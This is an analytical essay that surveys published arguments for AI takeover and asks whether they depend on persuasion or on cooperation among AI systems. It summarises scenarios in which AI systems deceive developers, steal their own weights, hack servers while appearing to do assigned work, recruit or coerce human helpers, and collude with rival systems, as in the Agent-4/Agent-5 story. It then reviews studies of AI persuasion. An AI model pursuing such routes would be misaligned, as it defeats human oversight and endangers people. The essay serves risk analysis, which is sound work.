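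Kokotajlo uses Cortés to argue against the common view that an AI starting in a single laboratory with few resources would need almost godlike powers to take over the world. He also cites two other cases from the early 1500s, Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire and Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of Indian Ocean ports for Portugal. In each, a small force with better technology, but not overwhelmingly better, quickly gained power over a much larger population.

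Kokotajlo argues that technology cannot be the whole explanation, because 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would probably not have taken over Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than he did. He guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. Pizarro, for example, interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs.

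Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, sums up his model as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror does this partly by becoming a Schelling point, the option people settle on because each expects the others to choose it too. The conqueror doesn't have to defeat every rival at once, since each victory brings in allies for the next battle. In nearly every respect, the conqueror gains power by influencing the weaker party, so Kokotajlo's argument differs from one based on gorillas.

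Historians and critics who draw on them have raised several objections, one of which concerns disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, killed the emperor who succeeded Moctezuma, and weakened the defenders of Tenochtitlan during the siege. If smallpox was the main reason Cortés won, the conquest provides little evidence about diplomacy. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also killed the Tlaxcalans and played no part in Afonso's success. After reading a long nineteenth-century history of the conquests, he concluded in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* that Cortés would have had a better than 10% chance of winning without the epidemic, and possibly better than 50%.

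That estimate is loose, and it partly rests on the claim that Cortés ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, while holding Moctezuma captive. Carballo says the sources disagree about whether Moctezuma was a puppet or was still trying to control the situation. The timing of the alliance is better evidence for Kokotajlo. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés in 1519, before the epidemic, so disease cannot explain why they did.

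Local rivalries are a stronger objection. The peoples of Mexico were already hostile to one another and looking for allies, so Cortés did not have to divide them. The Oxford University Press essay calls the war "a Mexican tragedy, not a Spanish military action against the Aztec Empire". Much of Cortés's apparent diplomatic skill may have been luck in arriving where so many people already wanted to bring down the Aztecs. A critic who replied to Kokotajlo, citing the historian Matthew Restall and others, adds that the Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who had no central empire to seize. Some Maya city-states held out until the end of the seventeenth century.

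The allies also had their own aims, and in 1521 they seemed to be achieving them. According to Oxford University Press, Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco (Texcoco) were the powers best placed to dominate the region when Tenochtitlan fell, and Spaniards kept fighting in and around the old empire for another 26 years, still outnumbered by the native soldiers beside them. The idea that a few hundred men had conquered an empire came largely from the Spanish veterans, who wrote to promote their achievements.

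Kokotajlo answers that a conquest should be judged by when the conquered lose their last realistic chance to expel the invader, not by when the invader gains complete control. The worst consequences may take a century to arrive. This is a fair reply for AI, since people would care less about when they were defeated than about whether they could still reverse it. But accepting it means conceding that for years the outcome depended on decisions made in Tlaxcala and Texcoco as well as on those made by Cortés.

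The historians' objections therefore weaken the claim that a small force can win by superior cunning, but strengthen the claim that it can win through other people's armies. An AI in Cortés's position would need a divided population in which some people expected to gain from its victory, but it would not have to be a brilliant diplomat to find them. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* points out that the Aztecs could have beaten Cortés if events had gone slightly differently, and that people might similarly defeat the first AI systems to attempt a takeover.

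### The limit of the animal case

Humans came to dominate wild animals while persuading hardly any of them. This shows that a stronger party can do without persuasion when it does not need the weaker party's help. It does not show that persuasion is weak, because people had little reason to persuade wild animals and no language to do it in. Nor does it show that an AI would not try to persuade people, who understand offers and threats, have labour and knowledge to give, and can organise.

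The history of conquest does not support the opposite conclusion, that an AI would have to win people over. The settlers Wolfe describes took land from people who could speak and fight, and got most of their labour elsewhere. An AI that could do physical work without people might be in a similar position, while one that depended on human workers would be closer to the East India Company. That dependence might also be temporary. Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans most before Tenochtitlan fell, and allies who are needed only until victory have little to bargain with afterwards.

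Hume saw the danger of treating these cases as the same. Right after his remark about animals, he wrote that the Europeans' great superiority over the Indians had "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with regard to them, and so to throw off every restraint of justice and humanity. The comparison was false, as the Tlaxcalans had shown Cortés in 20 days of fighting. Hume's next example is women, who he says were reduced in many nations to something like slavery. He thought that men acting together always had enough physical force to keep them there, but that women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" by charm and skilful address. Whether or not he was right about women, a physically weaker party that can talk may be able to turn members of the stronger group against one another, which no wild animal has done to humans.

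## What each argument for AI takeover requires

Most arguments that AI could take over include a story of how it might happen, and in most of these stories an AI persuades someone to do something. The arguments may not depend on that persuasion, because an argument requires only the steps that nothing else could replace. We can test whether an argument requires persuasion, or cooperation among AI systems, by removing that element from the story and checking whether the takeover still follows.

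Nearly every takeover story depends on some deception, so it should be considered separately from other forms of influence. People would retrain or shut down a system they knew was planning a takeover, so the system has to appear safe until they can no longer stop it. An AI that gives the answers its developers hope for during testing deceives them, but it only needs them to carry on as they already intended. It would need much more influence to get people to help it, whether through arguments, wages or threats.

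### One system acting alone

Bostrom's account dates from 2014, when no AI could hold a sensible conversation. As *Superintelligence 8* summarises it, the takeover has four phases:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself.
2. The AI comes to do most of the work of its own improvement, quickly becomes far more capable, and perhaps gains whichever of the six superpowers it lacked.
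3. It makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be nice, and escapes from human control if it needs to.
4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

The third phase requires deception, but it requires persuasion only if the AI has no other way to escape human control. Bostrom's list includes another way, which is hacking. An AI can also use hacking to steal money, computers and infrastructure, and it can use technological research to develop weapons and surveillance. Social manipulation is therefore one tool among several. An AI could also acquire it late, because Bostrom thinks a system with strong AI research skills might build its own social skills.

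Bostrom concludes that a "wise singleton" with human intelligence could eventually take over much of the reachable universe. A singleton is an internally coordinated agent with no opponents, and a wise one is also patient and careful about risks to its own survival. On this view, humanity lacks coordination and patience more than intelligence. But the argument assumes the agent has no opponents, so it cannot explain how an AI would defeat people in the first place.

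Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about life after the arrival of superintelligence has gone well, so his 2014 book remains his fullest account of how it could go badly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make an argument that relies even less on social skill. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI's *The Problem* likens the AI, as a minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed and so do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI expects such an AI to win through better technology, as a modern army would against one from the eleventh century.

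One objection is that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. MIRI concedes this, comparing a fast-thinking AI to a car that is a hundred times faster but still has to wait in traffic. It replies that such an AI would plan each test as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and would favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments much faster than human-sized equipment. Whether that reply is good enough is an engineering question, since the AI would face the same delays whether or not it could persuade anyone.

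Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a long story about an AI called Sable, which *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarizes. Sable gets past its safety guardrails, steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and runs the copy where nobody is monitoring it. It gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Stealing the weights requires hacking, and inventing the factories requires engineering. An AI would most obviously need people to gain access to the laboratories, though it might instead break into the computers that run the equipment.

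An earlier version by Yudkowsky relied on people for the same step. In a list of reasons for pessimism published in June 2022, he imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know who the client is to mix the results. The person contributes manual labor, which a laboratory robot or a technician doing a paid job could also supply.

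Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the Sable story is not a prediction. They add that an outcome can be easier to foresee than the path to it when many paths lead there.

### Hacking, money and engineering as substitutes

Of these three substitutes for persuasion, money relies most on influence, since paying people is a way of influencing them. But paying is easier than persuading, because an AI that hires a courier usually has to convince the courier only that the payment is real.

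AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) mentions payment and blackmail as ways for an AI to get its first helpers. It also describes the book's example of Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X that asked its audience for money to rent a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from donations. This shows that people will give money to an entertaining AI account, but it is weaker evidence that an AI could spend the money on something its donors would oppose.

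Money also works only while other people honour it. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried that an AI could trade well enough to collect a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that people would permanently shut the stock markets before letting a single trader become that dominant. The reply probably overstates how quickly governments would act, but a fortune does depend on banks and courts, unlike a stolen computer.

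Hacking depends least on people. A server runs any command that arrives with the right permissions, regardless of what its owner believes. Breaking in often involves people, for example when somebody opens a fraudulent email, but an intruder can also exploit a software flaw without contacting anyone. Engineering requires people to run the factories until the AI has robots that can build more robots.

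MIRI argues that an AI could prepare many approaches at once and that only one of them has to work. If so, the more other routes to power an AI has, the less persuasion matters to it. Suppose an AI has five routes, including persuasion, each with an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Without persuasion it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If the AI had only two routes, losing persuasion would cut the chance from 51% to 30%.

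The argument is weakest in assuming that the routes are independent. A failed attempt at one route could alert people to all the others, and a single precaution, such as keeping the weights on a well-guarded machine, could block several routes at once. Kraus similarly points out that people could have stopped Sable at each step where it succeeded. They could have taken its strange reasoning as a warning, guarded its weights and the laboratories better, or had cheap language models read everything it wrote.

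### Whether copies of one system cooperate

A single system could run as thousands of copies, and copies that divide up the work and share what they learn are cooperating in the sense used here. But copies that all aim only at the same final result are more like ants in one colony than the people at a buffalo jump. They have no free-rider problem, because none of them gains by leaving the work to the others.

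Copies of an AI would still have to coordinate. If ten thousand copies all choose the same task, they waste nearly all their effort, and if one copy makes an error, the rest are likely to make it too. Good messages and records can reduce these organisational problems.

The claim that copies of an AI share goals is an assumption. It holds if the copies all aim to raise the same company's profits. But some goals refer to the system that has them, such as getting a high score on its own task or keeping itself running. Copies with such goals have different aims despite the identical wording, and may compete for the same computers.

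In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans need a civilisation to take over the world, but that AI may not, because one system could be far more capable than any human. Their main argument therefore doesn't depend on copies. They add that if numbers did matter, an AI population could grow as much in minutes, through copying, as a human population does in centuries.

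According to AI Frontiers, the book also claims that an AI no more capable than a "moderately genius human" would outcompete people. That claim depends on the AI making copies of itself. Its advantages over a human genius are that it can multiply almost instantly, think faster and never rest, and the copies are useful only if they work toward the same goal. The argument therefore requires cooperation unless the system is far above human level.

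Kraus points out that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some might oppose it. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents could collude and leave humans out. Kraus replies that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. If there is only one advanced AI, it needs no allies to take over, but if there are many, it needs either the others' cooperation or a lead so large that they cannot interfere.

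Kraus also doubts that AI could advance this far while the rest of the world stayed the same. In the story, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing. Kraus finds such carelessness unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world with AI that capable.

### A modern human in the Stone Age

In a 2020 report, Ngo considers how much superior ability can achieve by itself. Ngo imagines one modern human sent to the Stone Age with today's knowledge and nothing else. Scientific knowledge makes modern people far more capable than Stone Age people, but Ngo very much doubts that this visitor could take over the world.

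The visitor may know that iron comes from ore, but smelting it takes charcoal, a furnace and several people whom others can feed while they work. To get that help, the visitor would have to learn a language and win over a band of hunters, much as Cortés had to win over the Tlaxcalans. A thousand modern people arriving together could divide the work among themselves and would have far better prospects.

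Ngo concludes that greater intelligence alone does not give AI control of the world. Control also depends on how the transition goes, so he gives weight to the fact that AI is software, which people can run on many computers at once. AI systems that work better with one another than with people could have both coordination and technology, the two advantages he credits for human control.

Yudkowsky and Soares make an argument that could answer Ngo, although they do not address it to him. They write that a handful of humans started out naked on the savannah and built a technological civilisation, while an AI would begin with humanity's existing industry. The human example supports Ngo at least as much as it supports them, because building that civilisation took a whole species and a very long time. Their point about existing industry is a better answer. In the Stone Age, only people and perhaps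 some dogs would follow instructions, whereas a modern factory or data centre is full of machines that do. An AI that can command machines has a substitute for the followers that Ngo's visitor would have to recruit.

Ngo sorts takeover scenarios into two groups. In the first, described by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a single AI gains power through technological breakthroughs, largely outside the ordinary economy. Ngo thinks how plausible this is depends mainly on how fast AI develops. In the second, which includes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's scenarios, many systems gain influence inside existing companies and institutions until people can no longer take it back. Persuasion is not a premise in either group, though a manager who hands decisions to an AI has to trust it.

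Two years later, Ngo gave influence a larger role. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which he wrote with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, suggests that misaligned systems could gain power either by developing weapons or by working as assistants who manipulate users emotionally, feed them biased information, and take over more and more of their decisions. Because these are alternatives, the argument still does not depend on manipulation.

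### A population of human-level AI

Holden Karnofsky's argument depends almost entirely on cooperation among AIs. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he argues that AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do, and asks how many copies of it there would be. Karnofsky was helping run Open Philanthropy when he wrote the piece, and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025.

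His answer rests on a difference in cost. Training a system takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains the first one already owns enough computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needed for human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. He measures computing in FLOP, or arithmetic operations:

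1. Training the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP in total.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
3. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10¹⁶ seconds is roughly 300 million years.

The owner could run 300 million copies for a year each instead of one copy for 300 million years. That is more than a thousand times Google's workforce, more than a hundred times the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to about 6% of the world's five billion working-age people. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power.

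The result depends on the ratio between the computing needed to train the AI and the computing needed to run a copy. If running a copy took ten times as much computing, which is the central estimate in Cotra's report, the same training run would support only 30 million copies. Karnofsky says that Cotra's central assumptions would still give a higher total, because they also require more computing for training. So if human-level AI is harder to create, its creators can run more copies once they succeed. Karnofsky assumed that they would succeed around 2036, and noted that a later date would mean more copies. An earlier date, with smaller training runs, should mean fewer.

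Recent estimates are far below 300 million. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's model GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. Karnofsky's method gives a similar figure for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size that outside analysts estimated for the largest runs of 2025. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per copy, that much computing would run about 160,000 copies for a year. The agreement is partly luck, since GPT-5 was not the human-level worker Karnofsky had in mind and may take more or less computing to run. If the number of instances quadrupled every year, it would grow from 200,000 to 300 million in a little over five years.

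Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on such counts because they doubt that one instance will ever be much like one person. They also note that today's instances do not all work together. The same model may be helping one company sue another while also helping the defendant's lawyers.

Three hundred million AI workers are a threat only if they work together, and Cold Takes assumes they do. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and he leaves the question of why to other essays. His reply to an important objection relies on the same assumption. The objection is that if many companies and governments have AI, their systems might keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that this would not help people if the systems had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate, because the outcome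 would then depend on the total strength of AI against the total strength of humans. This reply is correct given the assumption but has little force without it.

He compares the AI systems to a population on the verge of revolution. Most of the time they behave well, because isolated revolts fail. Meanwhile, people build more of them and give them more to do. They act once they see a chance of winning together.

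People could still turn off the servers, so the AI systems need what Karnofsky calls an AI headquarters, meaning property where they can run computers and factories without interference. He suggests several ways of getting one:

- They could recruit human allies through manipulation, threats or honest promises of better treatment after the takeover, and have those people rent the property.
- They could find security holes in the servers they already run on, and make it look as though they were still doing the company's work.
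- If they already operated drones and other military equipment, they could defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

The argument works without human allies, though they are prominent in the story, because the second route needs deception but no allies and the third could succeed by force. Allies matter more in Karnofsky's alternative case, in which people deliberately keep the number of AI systems small. One AI hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, and a few human recruits then rent computers to run more copies. Karnofsky notes that even in this case an AI might rent servers by posing as an ordinary customer, since cloud companies do not ask customers to appear in person.

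### When a takeover is worth attempting

An AI that could take over would not necessarily try. Carlsmith argued in a 2021 report that planning agents usually have some incentive to seek power. In a later essay, he writes that he had left this idea too vague, because some incentive is not enough. Seeking power must be the AI's best option overall.

The essay compares an AI to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company by hacking its payment system. Her choice depends on her chance of success, how satisfied she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Suppose, for illustration, that her job is worth 4, the money is worth 10, getting caught is worth −5, and lying and stealing subtract 3 from the value of a successful theft. With an even chance of success, theft is worth 0.5 × (10 − 3) + 0.5 ×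 (−5) = 1, which is less than her job, so she stays honest. Theft would be the better choice only if her chance of success were above 75%.

Persuasion and cooperation both affect this calculation. If an AI can gain power only by deceiving people, training it to dislike deception makes the attempt less attractive to it. If it also needs help from other AI systems, its chance of success depends on whether they would join in or report the plan, and it does not know which they would do.

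None of this matters much when an AI can take over very easily and in many ways, because it then has little reason to fear failure and can probably find a path that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom and other early writers mostly had this extreme case in mind, in which a single system has a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith considers such a lead worryingly plausible but thinks people may well be able to prevent it.

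Carlsmith is less hopeful about avoiding what he calls global vulnerability, in which people keep power only because AI systems choose not to seek it or because active efforts to restrict them succeed. Many systems together could create this condition even if none could take power alone. His argument needs at least one path to power that is likely enough to work, but it does not depend on either social route in particular.

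### A bargain between rival systems

Kokotajlo's posts on the conquistadors treated diplomacy as the missing factor in conquest. *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with four co-authors in April 2025, includes both routes. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain develops a misaligned system, Agent-4, and runs 300,000 copies of it, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Together the copies do as much thinking per hour as about 15 million people, so their speed makes up for part of the gap between their number and Karnofsky's 300 million.

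Agent-4 does the company's research, including the research meant to keep AI under control, and secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to it. In one ending, the company slows down, replaces Agent-4 with a safer system and keeps control. In the other, the company keeps racing, and Agent-5 wins the trust of officials, who deploy it throughout the government and armed forces. Agent-5 then strikes a deal with its misaligned Chinese counterpart. Both countries believe they are getting a jointly designed AI that will enforce a peace treaty, but the new system serves the two older ones. By 2030 the new system has enough robots that it no longer needs people, and it kills them with biological weapons.

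The story includes a great deal of persuasion, but competition with China has much of the same effect. Officials already fear falling behind, so Agent-5 needs to reassure them more than change their minds. The takeover depends more on deception, because the story would have followed its other ending if the company had discovered what Agent-4 was doing and acted on it.

The deal between the American and Chinese systems is the clearest case in these arguments of AI systems with different goals cooperating. Without it, the two might have fought, or one might have exposed the other to win human support. The takeover could still have happened if one system had been strong enough to defeat its rival. The scenario's dates have since been revised, but its steps do not depend on the original dates.

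### Losing control without a conspiracy

AI systems might also displace people without persuading them or agreeing with each other. Christiano's 2019 post *What Failure Looks Like* describes two ways this could happen.

In the first, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. Reported crimes are easier to count than all crimes, so a system that has to bring the number down may discourage people from reporting them. Similarly, it is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. As such systems come to run more of society, people gradually lose the ability to steer it, even though every measure is improving. The systems influence people throughout, but this is a by-product of doing too well at the wrong task, and nobody uses it as a means of taking over.

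In Christiano's second scenario, training happens to produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well because doing so earns them more responsibility. Eventually a shock, such as a war or a large cyberattack, causes a few automated systems to fail. The remaining systems then face less familiar conditions and start to fail too, until people cannot recover. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure.

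Correlated AI systems can fail at the same time without cooperating. Some of Christiano's systems stop obeying because they no longer gain anything by it, which may resemble a bank run. Depositors who rush to withdraw their money can ruin a bank without communicating, because each has the same reason to act at the same time. Keeping AI systems from communicating would therefore not rule out such a failure. The second story does need deception, however, or at least good behaviour that people misread, since otherwise nobody would have given these systems so much responsibility.

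In April 2023, Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, through takeover or any other means, within ten years of building powerful AI. More than half of the risk he saw therefore came from outcomes other than takeover.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humans could lose power even if no AI seeks it. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to give people something in return. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies, for example, could come to resemble an oil state that can ignore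 its citizens. These effects reinforce one another because people with less money have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect what they have left.

People who are no longer needed lose the bargaining power that the East India Company's Indian soldiers had. MIRI gives a similar warning, pointing out that humans did not keep trading with horses after they invented the car. It is responding to people who take comfort from the fact, shown by economists, that even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one.

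The main objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that people would notice and could respond, since they would begin with all the votes and nearly all the property. A population that lives well on dividends from AI companies might also not mind being unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues answer that every country and company faces competition from others that hand more over to AI, so whoever holds back first is at a disadvantage. The objection is stronger for the early stages than for the late ones, when those votes and property rights would depend on institutions that no longer need people. The process is an AI takeover only in a loose sense, because people may agree to every step and object only to the result.

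### The arguments compared

The table separates what each argument requires from the details its author's story adds. "Deception" here means that an AI passes for safe or useful without asking for help.

| Argument | Influence on people | Cooperation among AI systems | In the story but replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Deception | None beyond one system | Social manipulation |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Deception | Copies, if only near human level; rival AI systems, if they are strong enough to interfere | Paying, blackmailing or persuading helpers |
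| Ngo, 2020 | Deception or misplaced trust | Yes, unless one system gains a large technological lead | Manipulation of users (added in 2022) |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Deception | Yes, on a very large scale | Human allies |
| Carlsmith, 2021 and later | Depends on the paths available | Yes, if no system can win alone | Any single path to power |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Deception | Yes among copies; a deal with the rival unless one side can win | Winning over officials |
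| Christiano, 2019 | Misread good behaviour, in the second story | None, only similar responses to the same events | Manipulation as a by-product |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | None | None | AI that seeks power |

If people could prevent AI from persuading anyone, none of these arguments would fail, although most of the takeovers would become slower or riskier for the AI. Preventing AI systems with different goals from cooperating would weaken the arguments more. Karnofsky's argument would then apply only if one developer's copies were numerous enough to win by themselves, and a system like Agent-5 would have to defeat its rival and the humans separately.

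The arguments that still work after both changes depend on other conditions that are hard to meet. The argument made by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares works only if one system gains an enormous technological lead before anyone stops it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require such a lead, but it does require people to keep handing over work and decisions for years while they can still see what they are losing.

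## How much human help an AI takeover would need, and how well AI persuades

An AI that took control of the world today would still need people to run the power stations. Need is one of the three conditions that make influence worth using. It hardly ever held between people and wild animals, but it would hold between AI and people at least until machines could do the same work. How much persuasion a takeover requires depends on how long the AI would need people and what it would have to ask them to do.

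### What AI needs people for

Computers need electricity, and chips and power lines wear out. Somebody has to repair them, and making more chips means mining quartz, turning it into silicon and etching the circuits. In January 2026, Cotra, whose report supplied Karnofsky's computing figures, proposed a milestone based on this dependence, called a self-sufficient AI population. Such a population could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It includes the power supply, chip factories and robots as well as the AI systems.

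An AI that meant to kill everyone would have to reach this milestone first, or it would soon stop running. AI Impacts similarly notes that an AI would take a risk by killing all humans before it could run its whole supply chain. An AI that only wanted control could act earlier. Cotra thinks AI systems might hold power firmly while people still did key physical jobs, much as the East India Company ruled India with Indian soldiers.

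Machines can do nearly all the work in an industry and still depend completely on people. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, uses farming as an example. Without modern machinery, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall by 100%, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle. The share of tasks that machines perform is therefore a poor guide to whether AI could manage without people.

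An AI would not have to recruit most of the people it depends on, since an engineer keeps a power station running for a wage, whichever computers use the electricity. Before a takeover, it would need accomplices only for things nobody would do as part of their normal work, such as carrying its weights out of a guarded building or ignoring an alarm. After an open takeover, the engineers would know they were working for the AI and could stop, so it might have to pay, frighten or persuade far more people to keep power than it did to win it.

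### When AI could do without people

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not will within ten. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the chance of one within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree mainly about robots. Lee recalls that six years earlier, sidewalk delivery robots already worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still haven't spread that far. He expects humanoid robots to take even longer because they have to be cheap, durable and easy to repair. Even after somebody builds a prototype with all the relevant human abilities, he thinks producing 100 million or more good ones would take 10 to 20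 years. Cotra suspects that today's robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, in which case better AI would make existing hardware much more useful.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, agrees with Cotra about hardware. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so a machine under competent control can do skilled work. This answers doubts about robots' dexterity better than it answers Lee's doubts about cost, since an arm in a nuclear laboratory does not have to be cheap.

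Binder also estimates how quickly an automated economy could grow, using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. Once AI could do all human cognitive work and robots had replaced human labour, physical output could double roughly every year. Reaching that point would take longer. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of such AI arriving, and thinks factories might employ more people during the boom. So even on this fast schedule, AI would depend on human workers for some years after it could do all their cognitive work.

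Another difficulty Lee raises is that some knowledge has never been written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it's profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

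The number of people AI needs could fall a long way before it reaches zero. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a few "coerced people or willing defectors" would matter a lot for takeover. Lee doubts it will fall that low before robots can do nearly everything, because the remaining jobs are scattered. If AI needs a mineral from Chile, someone has to be at the mine there to do the work that machines can't.

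Both think AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces well before robots replaced them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that AI-directed human labour will come before fully autonomous factories. In that period AI would need many people for physical work but few for their expertise, so each worker would be easier to replace and would have less bargaining power.

AI may be able to end this dependence without persuading anyone. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own operations because automation will be faster and cheaper. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. A misaligned AI could wait while people built what it needed, provided they did not discover that it was misaligned.

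### AI against expert persuaders

An AI that did not want to wait would need willing helpers, and its chances would depend partly on how well it persuades. The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran four preregistered experiments (they published their plans before collecting the data), with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people.

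In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

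| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and averaged eight hours of paid research beforehand, and the best of them could win £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them came back and practised with the AI that had beaten them, using a tool that showed what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They narrowed the gap but did not close it. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

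The second experiment also tested an AI limited to roughly human speed and length. An elite debater typically took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation. The AI had been winning mostly by saying more, and these results show little sign that it had found better arguments than a world champion could.

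The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

### What makes conversational AI persuasive

An earlier and larger project also found that AI persuades mainly through facts, or apparent facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Telling a model to supply information made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques borrowed from psychology, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction to persuade.

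A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than how it was trained. Using ten times as much computing in training predicted a gain of about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5. The researchers also had a small open model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

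Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average. This counts against the common fear that a superintelligence will work out exactly what to say to each person. But the models had only a participant's starting opinion, their stated reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and political party. An assistant that had read someone's private messages for a year would have much more information, and nobody has measured how much that would help.

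### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion about policy is very different from recruiting a helper, so experiments that measure behaviour are more relevant. In the fourth experiment of the contest with experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

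Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied a slightly more public act, signing a real petition with one's name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, talking with an AI model that tried to get them to sign raised the share who did by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

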